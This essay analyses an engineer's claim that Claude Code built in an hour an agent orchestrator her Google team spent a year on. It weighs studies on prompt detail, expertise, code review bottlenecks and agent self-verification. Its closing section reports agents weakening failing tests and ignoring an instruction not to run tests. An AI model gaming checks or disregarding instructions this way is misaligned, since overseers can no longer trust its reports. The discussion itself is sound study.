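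Orchestrators now meet the first two conditions fairly well. The main designs differ on a handful of questions, and engineers have published working examples of most of these designs. But rules for choosing among them are missing. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, notes that builders have to read individual codebases and blog posts to decide, for example, between a permanent event store and a simple list of messages. Kim and colleagues proposed a rule for arranging agents, but it predicted poorly for new kinds of task and did not cover how to store state.

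Dogan said that her team spent the year validating options, which would fill this gap. Brooks thought it impossible to specify a modern product correctly before building and trying some versions of it. It is less clear how much the team settled. In her clarification, Dogan wrote that there had been no clear winner, but in a reply the same day she wrote that by the end she "knew the ideal architectural pattern". These could both be true if she had made up her mind and some of her colleagues hadn't, which would fit her remark that not everyone was aligned. Google's engineers were also still changing the basic design of AX, a similar system, well into 2026.

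### What three paragraphs can convey

Dogan's statements support different answers about whether the prototype relied on the team's knowledge. In her clarification, she wrote that coding agents can go very far "when prompted with the best ideas that survived". In the reply, she wrote that Claude Code "picked up the right design choices from a very minimal description". If the clarification describes her own prompt, she gave the agent the team's conclusions, whereas the reply implies that the agent chose the architecture itself.

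The two accounts are easier to reconcile once you notice that a prompt can steer a design without naming it. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, asked Claude Code to build a customer-service chatbot from three different descriptions:

- The first asked for a chatbot that answers product questions from a list of common questions. Claude Code wrote 141 lines in two files.
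- The second asked for replies in a fixed data format. The agent added a component to check the format, another to retry after an error and a third to supply a fallback answer, for a total of 472 lines.
- The third said that the chatbot could search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass a customer to a human. This version had 827 lines, including a loop for running tools and a database for storing state.

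Konrad and colleagues' summary of the third prompt mentions neither a loop nor a database. The agent added them because the chatbot couldn't do what the prompt described without something similar. The three chatbots also had different abilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording as cleanly as Konrad and colleagues suggest, though they present it as an illustration rather than proof.

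Dogan's description could have worked the same way. Suppose it said that jobs run for hours, machines sometimes fail and users come back later for their results. Together, these details rule out keeping everything in memory and point towards a saved log, though none of them is an instruction about design. An engineer who had watched several versions fail would know to mention them, while a newcomer might not. The year's lessons could therefore have shaped which requirements Dogan stated, and she could still truthfully say that she gave no instructions on architecture.

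*AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on task descriptions with different parts removed or blurred. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full descriptions. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. A short prompt with a clear goal can therefore produce something that runs but breaks rules the user never mentioned. *Context Before Code* (2026), which describes building two systems with coding agents, reports that the agents usually left out rules for keeping customers' data apart, checks on users' roles and the logic for background jobs unless the developers asked for them. Such omissions separate a toy version from a production-grade system, and an evaluator looking for the right overall architecture could easily forgive them.

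Experienced developers generally don't rely on minimal descriptions. One respondent quoted in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) recommended "overexplaining in a LOT of detail". Software architects in a focus group for *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) also stressed detailed specifications and observed that agents struggle when they start from an empty repository. Dogan gave Claude Code three paragraphs and an empty repository, so her result is surprising. That makes it more likely that her description was unusually informative or that the problem was unusually familiar to the model.

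But more detail doesn't always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found pairs of prompts in which the vaguer one led to correct code and the complete one did not. Making prompts less specific had almost no net effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Extra requirements can also make a task harder. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of developers' architecture notes for agents, cites an experiment in which the share of tests passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points as tasks added structural requirements, such as particular layers or ways of accessing data. Dogan may have made the job easier by leaving the architecture open, which let the agent choose a structure it already handled well.

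### Designs the model could have learned

Claude Code's model had plenty of public material to learn from. Durable execution was an established pattern before anyone applied it to AI agents. Netflix open-sourced Conductor, an engine for running long workflows reliably, in 2016. According to Orkes, which sells services built on Conductor, Tesla and LinkedIn also use it, and it has powered billions of runs. Restate, a software company, has published an account of how it built a durable-execution engine from first principles, and an article arguing that all systems eventually build on logs. Orkes and Restate are promoting their products, but their material shows the design ideas were publicly available.

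If the model had learned these patterns, it could have proposed one without help from Google's engineers. That would also explain why the result looked right to Dogan, since her team knew the same literature and may have settled on a design close to it. A match in one test is only weak evidence that the agent understood why the design was best. An agent choosing at random among the eight combinations described earlier would match her favourite one time in eight, and one that always chose the most widely published option would match whenever that was also her favourite.

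Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested what an agent does when it isn't given a design. Canedo had written a full architecture for a project-management service. Each part kept its own data and communicated with the others only through an event bus, a component that passes messages between parts so that they don't call each other directly. An agent running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 built the service three times from a prose description of this architecture, and three times from a list of features, data fields and the 25 kinds of request the service had to answer.

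All six programs handled every kind of request, and the two groups used almost the same number of tokens. None of the three programs written without the architecture had an event bus. The agent instead wrote a flat set of request handlers that shared one data store. A model judge scored these programs 5.08 out of 10 on average, and the other three 8.42.

This result is weak evidence that a model won't use a well-known pattern like the event bus unless someone asks for it. The overall score is the average of four marks, and two of them measured how closely the code followed Canedo's architecture and rules, which the agent hadn't seen. Those two marks account for 2.42 of the 3.34 points between the groups, and completeness and code quality account for the other 0.92. A shared store is also a sensible choice for a small program that runs on one machine. With only three runs in each group, the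 fairest reading is that the agent built the simplest structure that met the stated requirements. The requirements of a distributed orchestrator rule out more of the simple structures, so the agent would have had fewer ways to go wrong.

Canedo described the architecture in prose and in four more formal notations, and Sonnet 4.6 scored between 8.33 and 8.50 with all five. A strong model can therefore follow a design written in ordinary prose. If Dogan did put Google's surviving ideas into her prompt, plain English would have been enough to convey them.

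### What the expert adds

Dogan's knowledge also mattered after she had sent the prompt, because she had to decide whether the result was good and what to change. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published the largest study of how expertise affects results with the tool. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to read each transcript, rate the user's expertise in the task regardless of job title, and judge whether the session succeeded. For a "verified success", the transcript had to contain firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation.

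| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value, subject and date, so these differences aren't simply due to experts choosing different tasks. A bigger problem is how the model rated expertise. It used how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that goes badly could therefore make its user look less expert. Users who ask for tests are also more likely to produce the evidence that counts as verified success. The true effect of expertise may therefore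 be smaller than the differences in the table.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only a little better than intermediate users. If that holds for systems like Dogan's, a competent engineer who hadn't spent 2025 at Google might have gotten a working prototype almost as often as she would. But success in this study means users got what they set out to get, and an intermediate user may be satisfied with a design that an expert would reject.

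Users made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. By Dogan's account, Claude Code chose the architecture, so she delegated more of the planning than most people do, though she could still reject its choice. *SWE-chat* (2026), which sorted real sessions with coding agents by the user's behaviour, found that users often do so. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Dogan said in a follow-up that she was still iterating on the result, which suggests that she was doing some of this herself.

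A smaller experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), separates writing code from understanding it. In it, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code and added features to it without the agent.

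With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well. Agent users as a group scored much lower on the questions than chatbot users. Agent users were somewhat better at adding features, but only because they started from more accurate code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that difference, agent users did worse than chatbot users.

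The students were given a complete list of requirements for the game, while users in ordinary sessions have to decide for themselves what the software should do. That may be why the result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that novices succeed less often. The experiment also used a small game and GPT-4.1, a much weaker model than those available in 2026, so its results may not apply to a distributed system.

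### Naur's theory of the program

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, would have doubted that any prompt could contain what Google's engineers had learned. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory of the program. People who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the world it serves and why each part is the way it is. They can also see how to fit a requested change into the existing design.

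His main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the full code, extensive documentation and access to the first group. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities already in the design and would have added patches that destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

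The original programmers' role resembles Dogan's. Even if her three paragraphs left out most of what the team knew, she could use that knowledge to recognise a good design. Naur also thought that a new team should usually discard an old program and start again, because building a theory to fit someone else's code is slow and frustrating. Dogan similarly valued starting from scratch because the result was free of baggage. Coding agents make that advice much easier to follow. Fowler (2026) argues that architectural knowledge used to be embedded in the code because the code took so much work to reproduce, and that architecture becomes more important as that work disappears.

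Programmers disagree about whether a language model can have a theory in Naur's sense. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, says it can't. In the Hacker News discussion *Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and LLMs replacing human programmers*, the user n4r9 replied that anyone who calls a model's apparent theory an illusion must explain why a human's isn't one too.

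Naur's reasoning is open to a more specific objection. He held that a theory depends on noticing similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, and he compared this to recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Computers now recognise faces and tunes well because they learn from examples instead of following written rules. Naur may be right that engineers can't write their theory down, but a machine trained on millions of programs might still acquire a similar one.

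In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke accepts Naur's view of what engineers produce. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Programming with AI agents as theory building*, Goedecke sees evidence that agents build their own theories, at least for limited parts of a program and common patterns, but must rebuild them every session. Goedecke also estimates that only about 10% of an agent's output reaches production, because developers use their own theory to reject the rest. On this view, Claude Code could have understood a familiar kind of orchestrator well enough to write one in an hour, but Dogan would still have to remember next month why it was built that way.

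### Three imagined tests

The design knowledge could have been in the prompt, in the model or in Dogan's judgement of the result. These explanations predict different outcomes, so three hypothetical variations on her test would help to tell them apart.

| Variation | Knowledge in the prompt | Knowledge in the model | Knowledge in Dogan's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice submits Dogan's exact three paragraphs | Same design | Same design | Similar first draft, but the novice can't find or correct its faults |
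| Dogan writes a prompt using only what she knew in January 2025 | Different and probably weaker design | Same design | Similar first draft, but she can't tell whether it is the best option |
| An expert describes a problem with no published solution | Good design only if the description contains the main ideas | Familiar design that may not fit | Good design only after the expert rejects several drafts |

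The novice would probably get much the same first draft as Dogan, because the agent would receive the same text. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who used the agent produced equally accurate code from the same requirements, whatever their background. The novice's and Dogan's results would differ later, when the novice had to judge and improve the draft. This variation would therefore show how much Dogan's corrections added, but not whether the design came from her prompt or from the model.

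Giving Dogan the same version of Claude Code a year earlier would address that question. She was already an expert in January 2025 and could probably have written a reasonable description of the problem. If the agent had returned the design her team came to prefer, the year's work would not have been necessary to produce it. But she would have lacked her later reasons for trusting that design, and her colleagues would have had one more option to consider.

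Google's team learned by building several versions, and a coding agent would have made each one faster to build. The team would have had a prototype within an hour and could have generated the competing designs the same week. Even if the finished prototype depended on everything the team learned in 2025, the team might not have needed a whole year to learn it with such a tool. The time saved depends on how much of the year went into writing code and how much into running the versions, watching them fail and reaching agreement, and Dogan hasn't given that breakdown.

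A problem with no published solution would be the hardest of the three. Konrad and colleagues observe that without explicit rules, agents fall back on what was common in their training data, and that three popular app-building tools default to the same web technologies. An expert who had already solved the problem privately could put the solution in the prompt. Anyone else would first have to work it out, with or without an agent's help, as Sobolev did over the months it took to understand a new idea. Dogan's test was easier because engineers had been publishing designs for reliable distributed systems for years before Claude Code attempted one.

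## Whether company friction explains the year

In her first post, Dogan suggested another reason the work took so long, writing that "not everyone is aligned". Some readers concluded that Google's engineers could have had an orchestrator much sooner if they had agreed on one. On this explanation, the work took a year mostly because a large company makes decisions slowly, and Claude Code was fast because Dogan used it alone and didn't need her colleagues to agree.

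### Graham's and Power's replies

Paul Graham replied that the episode had shown him a new aspect of AI, that "it cuts through bureaucracy". He added, in the full reply quoted by PPC Land, that AI "will happily generate a version 1" if indecision paralyses a big organisation.

Graham starts from the premise that indecision held up Google's team. He adds that an agent can write a first version without waiting for anyone to decide, as Dogan had just demonstrated. He also assumes, without saying so, that a first version gets the organisation moving again, which won't happen if nobody adopts it.

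Dogan says Google had already built several versions during 2025. If indecision did paralyse anyone, it was probably in choosing among them, where one more version would help less than it would have at the start.

Thomas Power, another X user, made the broader claim that Claude had done more than speed up coding. Power wrote that a clear description of the problem now compressed "a year of committee debate", along with the work of getting people aligned, into an hour. Power concluded that the bottleneck had moved from implementation to explaining what you want.

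This conclusion doesn't fit its own premise. If debate filled the year, then debate was the bottleneck, not implementation. It is also hard to see articulation as the new slow step when Dogan's description was three paragraphs long. Power could answer that Dogan needed a year of experience to write those paragraphs, but in that case the debate helped produce the description, so the one-hour prototype didn't shorten the debate. The cutlefish post *TBM 427 the bottleneck strike again* doubts the idea of a single moving bottleneck and argues that product development "rarely has one obvious clogged pipe".

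### Dogan on red tape and jobs

Dogan partly agreed with Graham. About an hour before her long clarification on 4 January, she posted that most developers in the industry had long been unable to "just make things happen". Between the complexity and the red tape, she wrote, "it's a miracle that the whole thing isn't grinding to a halt". The post didn't mention Google. In a follow-up, she wrote that companies couldn't keep asking people who were "constantly fighting through conflict" to perform at 100%, and would have to remove the contention "or end up removing people".

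But in her clarification she also attributed the slowness to the difficulty of building infrastructure for many uses at a large company, which is separate from red tape. One team might want an orchestrator that starts short jobs instantly, while another needs jobs that survive for days and a third handles customers' private data. A design that suits one team may serve the others badly, so arguing about the design may be part of solving the problem.

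She also wrote that all the controversy around coding agents "is just a symptom" and that the main issue had always been the state of the industry and its job market. The posts that PPC Land quotes contain no evidence for this claim, and it doesn't help explain why the work took a year. It may explain some of the reaction, since an engineer who already fears redundancy will probably read "what we built last year in an hour" as a comment on the value of engineers.

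### What a first version can settle

A prototype can settle a dispute about facts. If two engineers disagree about whether a design can recover from a crash, they can build it, crash it and see what happens. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team at Anthropic, uses agents this way. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on her May 2026 talk in London, she generated three pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting) instead of drawing on a whiteboard. Her colleagues could then compare actual code instead of descriptions.

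A prototype is less useful when people disagree about whose needs come first, because each side can now build its own. In his conference talk *Engineering at AI Speed*, Adam Wolff, an engineer on the Claude Code team, recommends shipping everything and editing later. He admits that two colleagues may ship very similar features and then have to decide whether to keep one or combine them. He says Claude Code has "a bunch of overlapping features" and that the team is still working out how they fit together. The team could postpone these decisions because code takes little effort to write, but it still has to make them.

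Postponing is riskier with an orchestrator than with a feature in a terminal program, because other teams build on an orchestrator and can't easily switch later. At Google, Dogan's prototype might have helped her case a little, since an outside tool had produced the design she preferred. But a colleague who favoured a different design could have asked Claude Code for that one just as quickly.

### Delay that buys information

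Graham treats time spent waiting for agreement as waste. That time is wasted only if nothing people learn while they wait could change the decision.

In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung describes a wasteful weekly review that her team held at an earlier job. Many people sat in one room working on laptops, and each looked up to report their own status, then went back to the screen. When she asked why they were having the meeting, everyone realised it wasn't needed, and they cancelled it. Nobody had been listening, so the meeting probably didn't change any decisions.

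Wolff's example is a failed experiment in which he replaced the plain text files that stored Claude Code users' conversations with SQLite, the small database that AX also uses. Within a week, users reported that Claude Code wouldn't start, because the new version needed a component that matched each computer's operating system and processor. SQLite also locks the whole database whenever a program writes to it, which caused trouble for people with 15 or 20 copies of Claude Code open at once. After about two weeks, Wolff went back to text files.

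Those two weeks changed the decision. Wolff had worked at the financial firm Robinhood, where keeping records consistent mattered more than keeping the service available. He learned that users of a coding tool care most about being able to start it. But he could have learned about SQLite's limits on simultaneous use without shipping the database. A colleague found them in SQLite's documentation, and Wolff partly blames himself for not checking. A design review, which many engineers would call red tape, might have caught that problem before any user did.

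Other problems only appear in use. Wolff also rebuilt the part of Claude Code that runs terminal commands. He spent three weeks working out how to copy each user's terminal settings, then seven months fixing faults caused by users' unusual configurations. He had Claude Code throughout and could release changes internally whenever he liked. One component took that long even under those conditions, so a year spent comparing several complete orchestrators isn't, by itself, a sign of bureaucracy.

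### Conway's law

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, an idea now known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to write a compiler for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

The law suggests why Google might have ended up with several orchestrators and no clear winner. Teams that rarely talk to each other will each build a system around their own needs, and choosing one system means the other teams have to give something up. Dogan worked alone with one agent, so no boundary between teams could shape her prototype. But those boundaries matter again once other teams want to use the prototype, because someone has to connect it to systems those teams control. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic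 Code Review*, similarly points out that someone who codes alone and has no users faces a different problem from a team maintaining a decade-old program.

Some evidence suggests that these boundaries limit what AI tools can do. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the researcher Gene Kim describes a pilot at Adidas. Teams that could change their software independently and got quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose work depended closely on the company's central business-planning system gained little or nothing. The pilot covered only one company, and its measures included counts of code changes, which AI tools inflate.

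If the same pattern holds at Google, it is a problem for Graham. The more of the year friction explains, the less Claude Code would have helped the team, because its members would still have had to agree with each other. Dogan avoided bureaucracy by working on a private project over a weekend, which she could have done without an agent, though much more slowly.

### Where the time goes once code is cheap

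Anthropic's staff say that writing code is no longer the slow part of their work. Wolff says that teams used to hold long design debates because implementation took a long time and a wrong choice wasted months. He can now prototype almost any change within a day, and the slower steps are getting it into production and learning from users. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, reports that Fung said on a podcast that "coding is no longer the bottleneck." Her team has largely replaced design documents with prototypes, and she wrote that verification, code review and security now slow it down instead.

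Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim. In *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a marketing text from August 2026, it tells companies that their old approval gates and reviews are stalling the gains from Claude Code. A customer who believes this will blame disappointing results on its own procedures rather than the product. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that Boris Cherny listed the successive bottlenecks as writing, review, and then maintainability and security. Anthropic also sells tools for review and security. It has been more careful about its own output. It reported roughly eight times as much code per engineer as before, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because counting lines rewards volume.

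The Claude Code team is also unusual because its engineers use their own product all day and can get feedback from colleagues within hours. When an audience member asked Wolff how his approach would work in finance, with its compliance rules, Wolff said he hadn't thought about it in depth and would start with internal tools.

A working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton provides better evidence. Woodruff (2026) summarises it in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Chen and Stratton studied 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so they could compare each firm before and after adoption with firms that adopted earlier or later.

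| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (finished tasks in the firm's tracking system) | +13.7% |
| Time from submitting a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |

The rise in resolved issues was only borderline significant. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so the extra reviewing may have caught many of the faults in the additional code. Firms that pay for analytics are probably better organised than most, as Woodruff points out, and the typical company may cope less well.

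Firms can't easily fix this by hiring more reviewers. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms picked reviewers at random. The same limit would apply to a new orchestrator, which only a few people at Google would know well enough to judge.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a much larger slowdown, a 441.5% increase in median review time reported by the analytics vendor Faros AI. Faros compared each organisation's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use, which exaggerates the difference, and other things may have changed between those periods. It also found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review, so some companies appear to have avoided the wait by skipping review. Chen and Stratton's estimate is the more reliable guide to a typical firm.

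Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that tools that work alongside the developer raised coding activity by up to 140%, but releases rose by 30%. The researchers attribute the gap to human steps that hadn't changed, such as reviewing code and launching the product.

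AI reviewers haven't removed the queue so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that 82% had used AI for reviewing, but found no sign that this had solved the problem of reviewing so many changes. The survey can't show whether AI review helps, because people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try it.

DORA, a research programme run by Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and asked about friction. Those who relied more on AI reported faster delivery but also more failed releases and urgent fixes, and they reported about as much friction as everyone else. DORA hypothesises that friction moves from manual work to "deciding and verifying". The pattern seems to have lasted, even though tools have improved a great deal since then. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting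 Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which only 28% of developers reported noticeably less friction than before AI.

None of these studies measured how long engineers take to agree on an architecture, which is the delay Graham and Power had in mind. They do show that making code easier to produce leaves much of the human work in place and can add to it.

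The evidence closest to Dogan's situation comes from inside Google. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analyse 1,110 comments that Google's software engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025, while Dogan's colleagues were still comparing orchestrators. The engineers said that AI tools sped up their work, but that they spent much of the saved time checking the output. One wrote that reviewing someone else's code "is so much harder than writing it". They could build a prototype almost instantly, but handling unusual cases and connecting it to Google's internal systems sometimes took more effort than building the whole project by hand. Dogan's prototype had not yet reached this stage, which the engineers found slowest. These are comments rather than measurements, and probably few of them concern Claude Code, which Google restricted to open-source work.

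## Letting the agent check its own work

Google's engineers reported that checking the output took up much of the time they saved. An agent that checks its own output could reduce that work. Self-checking could also help explain how Claude Code turned three paragraphs into a working prototype in an hour, because an agent that finds its own mistakes can keep going without waiting for a person. The Decoder's January report on Dogan's post ended with Boris Cherny's advice on using Claude Code, including his top tip, which was to give Claude a way to verify its work.

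### Cherny's thread of 2 January

Cherny posted the advice in an X thread dated 2 January 2026, saying that many people had asked how he used the tool. Dogan posted at 23:57 UTC that day, apparently some hours after the thread. The Decoder wrote only that the two came out around the same time, and there is no sign that either prompted the other.

InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* reports that Cherny ran five sessions at once on his laptop and another five to ten on Anthropic's website. Each local session had its own copy of the code, so the agents couldn't overwrite each other's work. He abandoned 10% to 20% of sessions because something unexpected happened. To prepare a pull request, he started in plan mode, where Claude proposes an approach before editing anything, and revised the plan with Claude until he liked it. He then let Claude edit without asking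 permission for each change, and wrote that Claude "can usually 1-shot it".

Cherny wrote that giving the agent a feedback loop to check its work can double or triple the quality of the final result. Claude tested his changes to the web version of Claude Code by opening a Chrome browser and trying the interface, and it kept revising until the code worked and the interface felt good to use.

By June 2026, Lichtenberg reports, Cherny had managed a few hundred agents on the morning of a conference talk and tens of thousands on some days. Cherny said another Claude now wrote the prompts in most Claude Code sessions. Nobody can refine plans by hand with hundreds of agents in a morning, so his January habit can't cover most of that work. At Anthropic, several Claude instances with distinct personas also reviewed pull requests, and a person still approved them. Cherny said this caught "pretty much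 every bug", but he gave no figures.

### How a verification loop works

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the loop, in which an agent fixed a fault in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent had to make a function reject an argument of the wrong type. Its first patch checked the type only if the argument wasn't empty, so the function still accepted an empty list. A test using an empty list failed because the function didn't raise an error. The agent read the failure, changed the condition to cover empty arguments too, and reran the test, which passed.

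The agent needs a check it can run by itself, with a result it can't easily misread. Anthropic advises engineers to run all their tests with one command that reports an error if any fail, and to set a measurable target, such as passing a named group of tests. To fix a bug, the agent should write a test that reproduces it, confirm that the test fails for the expected reason, and then repair the code without editing the test. For a web page, the agent can take a screenshot, compare it with the intended design and adjust the page, usually over two or three rounds.

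Engineers can enforce parts of this with a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point. A hook can block edits to the test files so that the agent can't make a failing test pass by weakening it. But not every hook checks the agent's work. One that Cherny shared runs a code formatter after each edit and ignores any error the formatter reports, so it never sends the agent back to fix something.

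Anthropic distinguishes this loop, which runs throughout a task, from a review of the finished work by a second agent. The second agent starts with a fresh context, so the reasoning that produced the code doesn't influence its assessment.

Claude Code later gained a ready-made check, described in Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (July 2026). A skill is a file of written instructions that the agent can load, and the one called /verify builds the application, runs it and observes the effect of a change. Members of the Claude Code team run /code-review to look for bugs, then /simplify to clean up the changes, then /verify to test the whole application. Users can write their own skills for rules that standard tools don't cover. One such skill has Claude check that every logged error message includes the failed request's number but never its contents. Anthropic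 warns that long chains of skills can use more tokens, but it gives no measurements of how much they improve the results.

### What "two to three times" could measure

Cherny gives no data for the figure in his thread and doesn't define quality. If he meant the share of tasks that end correctly, which is the most obvious reading, quality can double only if the agent succeeds at most half the time without a check, and triple only if it succeeds at most a third. Cherny also wrote that Claude usually finishes in one pass once the plan is good, which suggests a rate above half. He may have been describing sessions that already included a verification loop. Or he may have meant something else by quality, such as the number of faults left for him to find, which could easily fall from six to two.

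Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time and gets three independent attempts. With a perfect check, it fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. It succeeds the other 78.4% of the time, almost twice the rate of a single attempt.

Now suppose the check accepts 30% of wrong answers. Each attempt is then correct and accepted 40% of the time, and wrong but accepted 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. The other 42% of the time, the check rejects the answer and the agent tries again. Over three attempts, the agent ends with a correct answer 40% × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42²) = 63.9% of the time, and with a wrong answer that passed 18% × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42²) = 28.7% of the time.

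| Check | Attempts | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Perfect | 3 | 78.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Accepts 30% of wrong answers | 1 | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Accepts 30% of wrong answers | 3 | 63.9% | 28.7% | 7.4% |
| Also rejects 20% of correct answers | 3 | 56% | 31.5% | 12.5% |

With the imperfect check, extra attempts produce more correct answers but also more wrong ones that pass it. An accepted answer has a 69% chance of being right (40 out of 58), whether the agent tries once or a hundred times. After one attempt, the user knows that 42% of the tasks failed. After three attempts, the agent reports success on nearly all the tasks, and the user has to find the wrong answers among them.

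The last row covers the opposite error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests in open-source projects can be overly strict because they were written for one particular change, not for every valid solution. An agent may then replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task the first time will usually misunderstand it again. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. On ordinary bug-fixing tasks, this raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83%. If the attempts had been independent, a second one alone would have raised it to 96%.

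### Whether running the code helps

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of letting agents check their work by running code. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode 200 bug-fixing tasks from two versions of SWE-bench. Each agent attempted every task under five conditions, for 3,000 runs in total. In the strictest condition, the researchers told agents in the prompt not to run tests and didn't install the software the projects needed. In the least restrictive, agents could run code any number of times.

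Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, fixed 63% of the faults in the first set without running code and 64% when it could run code without restriction. In the second set, SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 64% and 67%. Codex did slightly better without execution on one set and slightly worse on the other. On average, the two commercial agents fixed 1.25 percentage points more faults when they could run code freely, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without execution, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time.

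Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the instruction not to, so Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified tasks with the relevant commands blocked. It then fixed 63%, four points below the unrestricted figure. Each set had only 100 tasks, so random variation could hide a real gain of several points, but not a doubling.

Part of the explanation is that in 54% to 66% of cases, the commercial agents made one edit and never revised it. Strong models can also often predict what code will do. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) cites a system in which a model works through a program step by step, as the computer would, and predicts test results with over 98% precision and recall on a set of short Python exercises.

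The agents' own checks also missed most of the mistakes that reached the final patch. Among the commercial agents' failed cases, 81% to 100% had passed whatever validation the agent ran. The check in the example above, which accepts 30% of wrong answers, gives a result close to the lower figure, with 80% of the failures having passed after three attempts.

These results may understate how much the loop helps with a new system. Most SWE-bench faults need a small change to a working program, whereas Dogan's prototype started from scratch. Suppose a new program has 50 parts, each with a 95% chance of working the first time. The chance that all 50 work the first time is less than 8%. An agent that can run the program can find the broken parts one by one, but an agent that can't would probably deliver a program that doesn't start. Lin and colleagues didn't test tasks like this, so their study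 limits Cherny's claim for bug fixes but provides little evidence about building a prototype.

### Tests that share the author's blind spot

When no tests exist, as in Dogan's empty folder, the agent has to write them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models wrote tests while working on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5, probably the model Dogan used, wrote new test files in 83.6% of its attempts and solved 74.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them in only 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them almost every time and solved 63.4%.

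Models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts to encourage or discourage writing tests, for four of the models but not Opus 4.5. The number of tasks solved changed by between 0 and 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. One reason may be that the test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but the test still passes if the value is wrong, so the agent has to notice the error itself.

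Tao and colleagues explain that if an agent overlooks empty lists, it will write code that fails on them and tests that never include one. The tests pass, so the agent stops. More tests from the same agent may not help, since it overlooks the same case each time.

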